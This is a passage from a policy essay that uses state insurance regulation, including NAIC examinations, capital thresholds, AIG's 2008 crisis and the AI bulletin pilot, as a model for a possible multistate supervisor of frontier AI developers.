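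At least once every five years, examiners also visit the company to test its records and interview its managers. Iowa would lead the visit while examiners from Wisconsin and Pennsylvania examined the group's other insurers. The group pays for the examination. The other 27 states normally rely on the report instead of sending their own teams.

The capital calculation determines when Iowa can or must act. Suppose the formula, which accounts for the insurer's particular risks, produces a control level of $100 million. If the company's capital falls below $200 million, it must give Iowa a recovery plan. Below $150 million, Iowa examines the company and can order corrections. Below $100 million, Iowa may take over the company, and below $70 million it normally must. These thresholds are hard to ignore, even for an official who would rather avoid a fight with a local employer, and no comparable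 measure exists for frontier AI.

### How well the system has worked

Much of the trouble that nearly brought down AIG in September 2008 began outside the insurers that states supervised, although the near-collapse is the usual argument against state regulation. AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary that wasn't an insurance company, had promised to cover losses on more than $500 billion of other companies' debt. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision was responsible for overseeing the parent company because AIG owned a savings bank.

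States did supervise AIG's life insurers, which had made a large mistake of their own. They lent out bonds in return for cash and invested much of it in mortgage-backed securities, although the borrowers could demand their cash back at short notice. Eric Dinallo, then New York's insurance superintendent, told the Senate in 2009 that regulators had noticed the danger and been working with AIG to shrink the program. It had fallen from $76 billion to $58 billion by September 12, 2008, but this was too slow, and the life insurers lost about $21 billion on the program that year. The federal rescue covered much of the loss. The economists Robert McDonald and Anna Paulson concluded in *AIG in Hindsight* (2015) that some of these insurers would probably have been insolvent without help.

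Dividing supervision by company made this harder to stop. An affiliate pooled the cash from insurers chartered in several states, so each home regulator was responsible for only part of the risk. In 2010 the NAIC changed its model law on insurance groups to require each group to report risks from any of its companies.

Defenders of the state system point out that few insurers failed in the crisis, while 465 banks failed between 2008 and 2012. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office found that the crisis had a limited effect on most insurers and their customers. This is evidence in the states' favor, but the comparison with banks overstates their success. Customers can't withdraw money from an insurer as quickly as from a bank, and the Treasury also put money into two other large insurance groups, Hartford and Lincoln.

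#### Uneven laws

States reliably adopt model laws when they would lose something by refusing. By 2022 every state had changed its law on foreign reinsurers, because a 2017 agreement with the European Union would otherwise have let the federal government override state law. States faced less pressure to pass a 2017 model law on data security. The Treasury urged them to pass it within five years, but fewer than half did.

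#### Closeness to industry

Insurance commissioners often move between government and the companies they regulate. The economist Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva found that more than a third of commissioners took insurance jobs after leaving office, and that those who did had been more lenient regulators. InsuranceNewsNet's *Switching Sides* reports that critics see the influence of these moves in the NAIC's guidance on AI, which was acceptable to the industry but bitterly disappointed consumer groups.

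Competition between states can also weaken oversight. In 2026 insurers controlled by Mark Walter, the chief executive of Guggenheim Partners, disclosed that they should have labeled more than $20 billion of loans as affiliated, meaning they involved connected businesses. Federal prosecutors are investigating. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports that Marc Rowan, who runs the investment firm Apollo, blamed Delaware's regulators for missing this and warned that states may loosen their rules to attract insurers.

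The NAIC told Senator Elizabeth Warren that its recent rule changes show "the state-based system performing its longstanding function" of adapting to markets. It referred questions about the two insurers under investigation to Delaware. Delaware's department is accredited, so the case suggests that a state can pass the NAIC's reviews and still miss a very large error.

### How insurance regulators examine AI

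The same system now covers insurers' own use of AI, such as in pricing or claims. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on this in December 2023. A commissioner can issue a bulletin without the legislature because it explains how the regulator interprets existing law. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Model Bulletin* (2024), the bulletin's main point is that a decision made with AI must comply with the same laws on unfair trade practices and discrimination as any other. Under the bulletin, insurers should also have a written program for managing their AI systems.

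By May 1, 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to NAIC (2026). Twenty of those states adopted it in 2024, and only four have done so since. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own rules or guidance, and the other 22 states have neither. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) had not seen significant enforcement by May 2025.

Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began a pilot in March 2026 to test a common set of questions about AI for insurers. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* describes the four parts of this questionnaire, which cover how much AI a company uses, how it governs its AI systems, the details of high-risk ones and the data behind them. The states planned monthly calls to avoid sending a company duplicate requests. They decided together which insurers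 to include, according to a meeting summary from NAIC (2026). Florida and Louisiana took part without having adopted the bulletin.

The pilot needed no new law because insurance regulators can already examine companies. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* reports that states also planned to use their examination powers to keep companies' answers confidential. Neither Cal OES nor New York's AI office has a similar express power to examine frontier developers.

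Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes the latest draft of the questions. Examiners would ask for documents supporting managers' claims and check whether an employee who reviews an AI system's decisions has real authority to reverse them. They could also ask how an insurer learns about changes or incidents in a model it buys from another company, which might give states an indirect view of frontier developers. After more than 20 comment letters, mostly from industry groups and vendors, the drafters removed a question on whether insurers test for "proxy relationships", in which harmless-looking data stands in for a trait such as race.

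NAIC members were due to vote on the draft in mid-November 2026, but it is unclear whether they adopted it. Even if they did, they took more than six years to move from general principles on AI, adopted in August 2020, to a common examination tool. Hilton reported in *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* that regulators have conceded they must move faster. They were also split over whether to write a binding model law, according to *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* (Hilton, 2025). Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, argued in August 2026 that such a law would help preserve state regulation (Ross, 2026).

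### Designing a similar body for frontier AI

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for a multistate frontier AI supervisor, but a few people have suggested related approaches. Trooper Sanders, who heads the nonprofit State AI Safety Roundtable, recommends creating national policy through interstate compacts and joint action by governors (Sanders (2026), in *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI*). Tech Policy Press' *Do We Need a NIST for the States* discusses how states could put strong AI policy into effect nationally.

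Insurance regulators need an elaborate system because they divide thousands of companies among fifty departments, but overseeing five to ten frontier developers would require a much simpler one. A closer model may be how state financial regulators examine large payment companies. In 2020 they introduced "One Company, One Exam" for 78 of these firms, in which one state leads a joint team and the others rely on its work. Their association also published a common guide to examining AI in September 2026, with sample questions and lists of documents to request, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026).

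#### Lead states and shared examiners

If each developer's lead state were the one where it has its headquarters, California would supervise most of the large developers, while Washington and Texas, which have no frontier laws, would supervise Microsoft and xAI. It would make more sense to choose the lead state from those that have a frontier law. For example, New York could lead for Microsoft and Illinois for xAI. That would also keep the whole system from depending on California's budget and politics.

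The states could avoid civil service pay scales by hiring the examiners through a nonprofit like the NAIC, which hires its own staff. If the examiners were paid at the middle of Anthropic's salary range, a 25-person team would cost each of seven developers about $2.1 million a year. But with so few companies paying fees, the nonprofit could lose a seventh of its income if one developer refused to pay and went to court, a risk the NAIC doesn't face.

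The examiners would also need legal authority. Each legislature would have to authorize its regulator to inspect developers and to delegate that work to a shared team. Attorneys general already run joint investigations, but these don't fill the gap because they concern particular suspected violations and usually end when the case does.

#### Common forms and confidentiality

California, New York and Illinois could agree on a single incident form now, but they would have to change their laws to have one office receive it for all three. Insurance regulators have also found it difficult to centralize reporting. In August 2025 they were still working on a central portal for cyberattack reports, partly because they had to research the states' different notification rules (Mayer Brown's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, And Technology (H) Committee* (2025)).

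The three frontier laws already let a developer meet some state duties by following an equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. Legislatures could extend those clauses to accept a report filed with the lead state. They would also need matching confidentiality rules. Insurance regulators already have a common agreement for this.

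#### Consent from Congress

The Constitution forbids states from making compacts with each other without the consent of Congress, but the Supreme Court has read this narrowly. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), it allowed a compact for joint tax audits without consent because the states gained no power they lacked on their own, could reject the commission's rules and could leave at any time. By the same reasoning, an interstate AI body that shared examiners and recommended standards would probably not need consent.

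Giving a multistate body binding powers is riskier. More than 40 states have joined a compact that lets life insurers file a new policy once instead of in every state, but Congress never consented to it. In *Amica Life v. Wertz* (2020), Colorado's supreme court held that the commission that runs the compact couldn't override a Colorado statute. The commission's standard let insurers refuse to pay for a suicide within two years of the start of a policy, while the statute allowed only one year. A multistate AI commission could lose the same way if its rules conflicted with a member state's law.

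Congressional consent would solve much of this problem, because the Supreme Court treats a compact as federal law once Congress has properly approved it. But Congress normally gives consent by passing a law or joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress could also attach conditions, such as a ban on stricter state rules.

#### Whether states want one

Governors don't seem to be asking for such a body. On November 22, 2026, the National Governors Association recommended that the federal government oversee AI risks of national and international scope, while states govern how people use AI in areas the states already regulate (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). OpenAI argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead testing because no state can fully match its expertise,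 resources and access. A shared team would partly answer that objection because it could hire more evaluators than any one state probably would, but it couldn't give state officials access to classified information about weapons.
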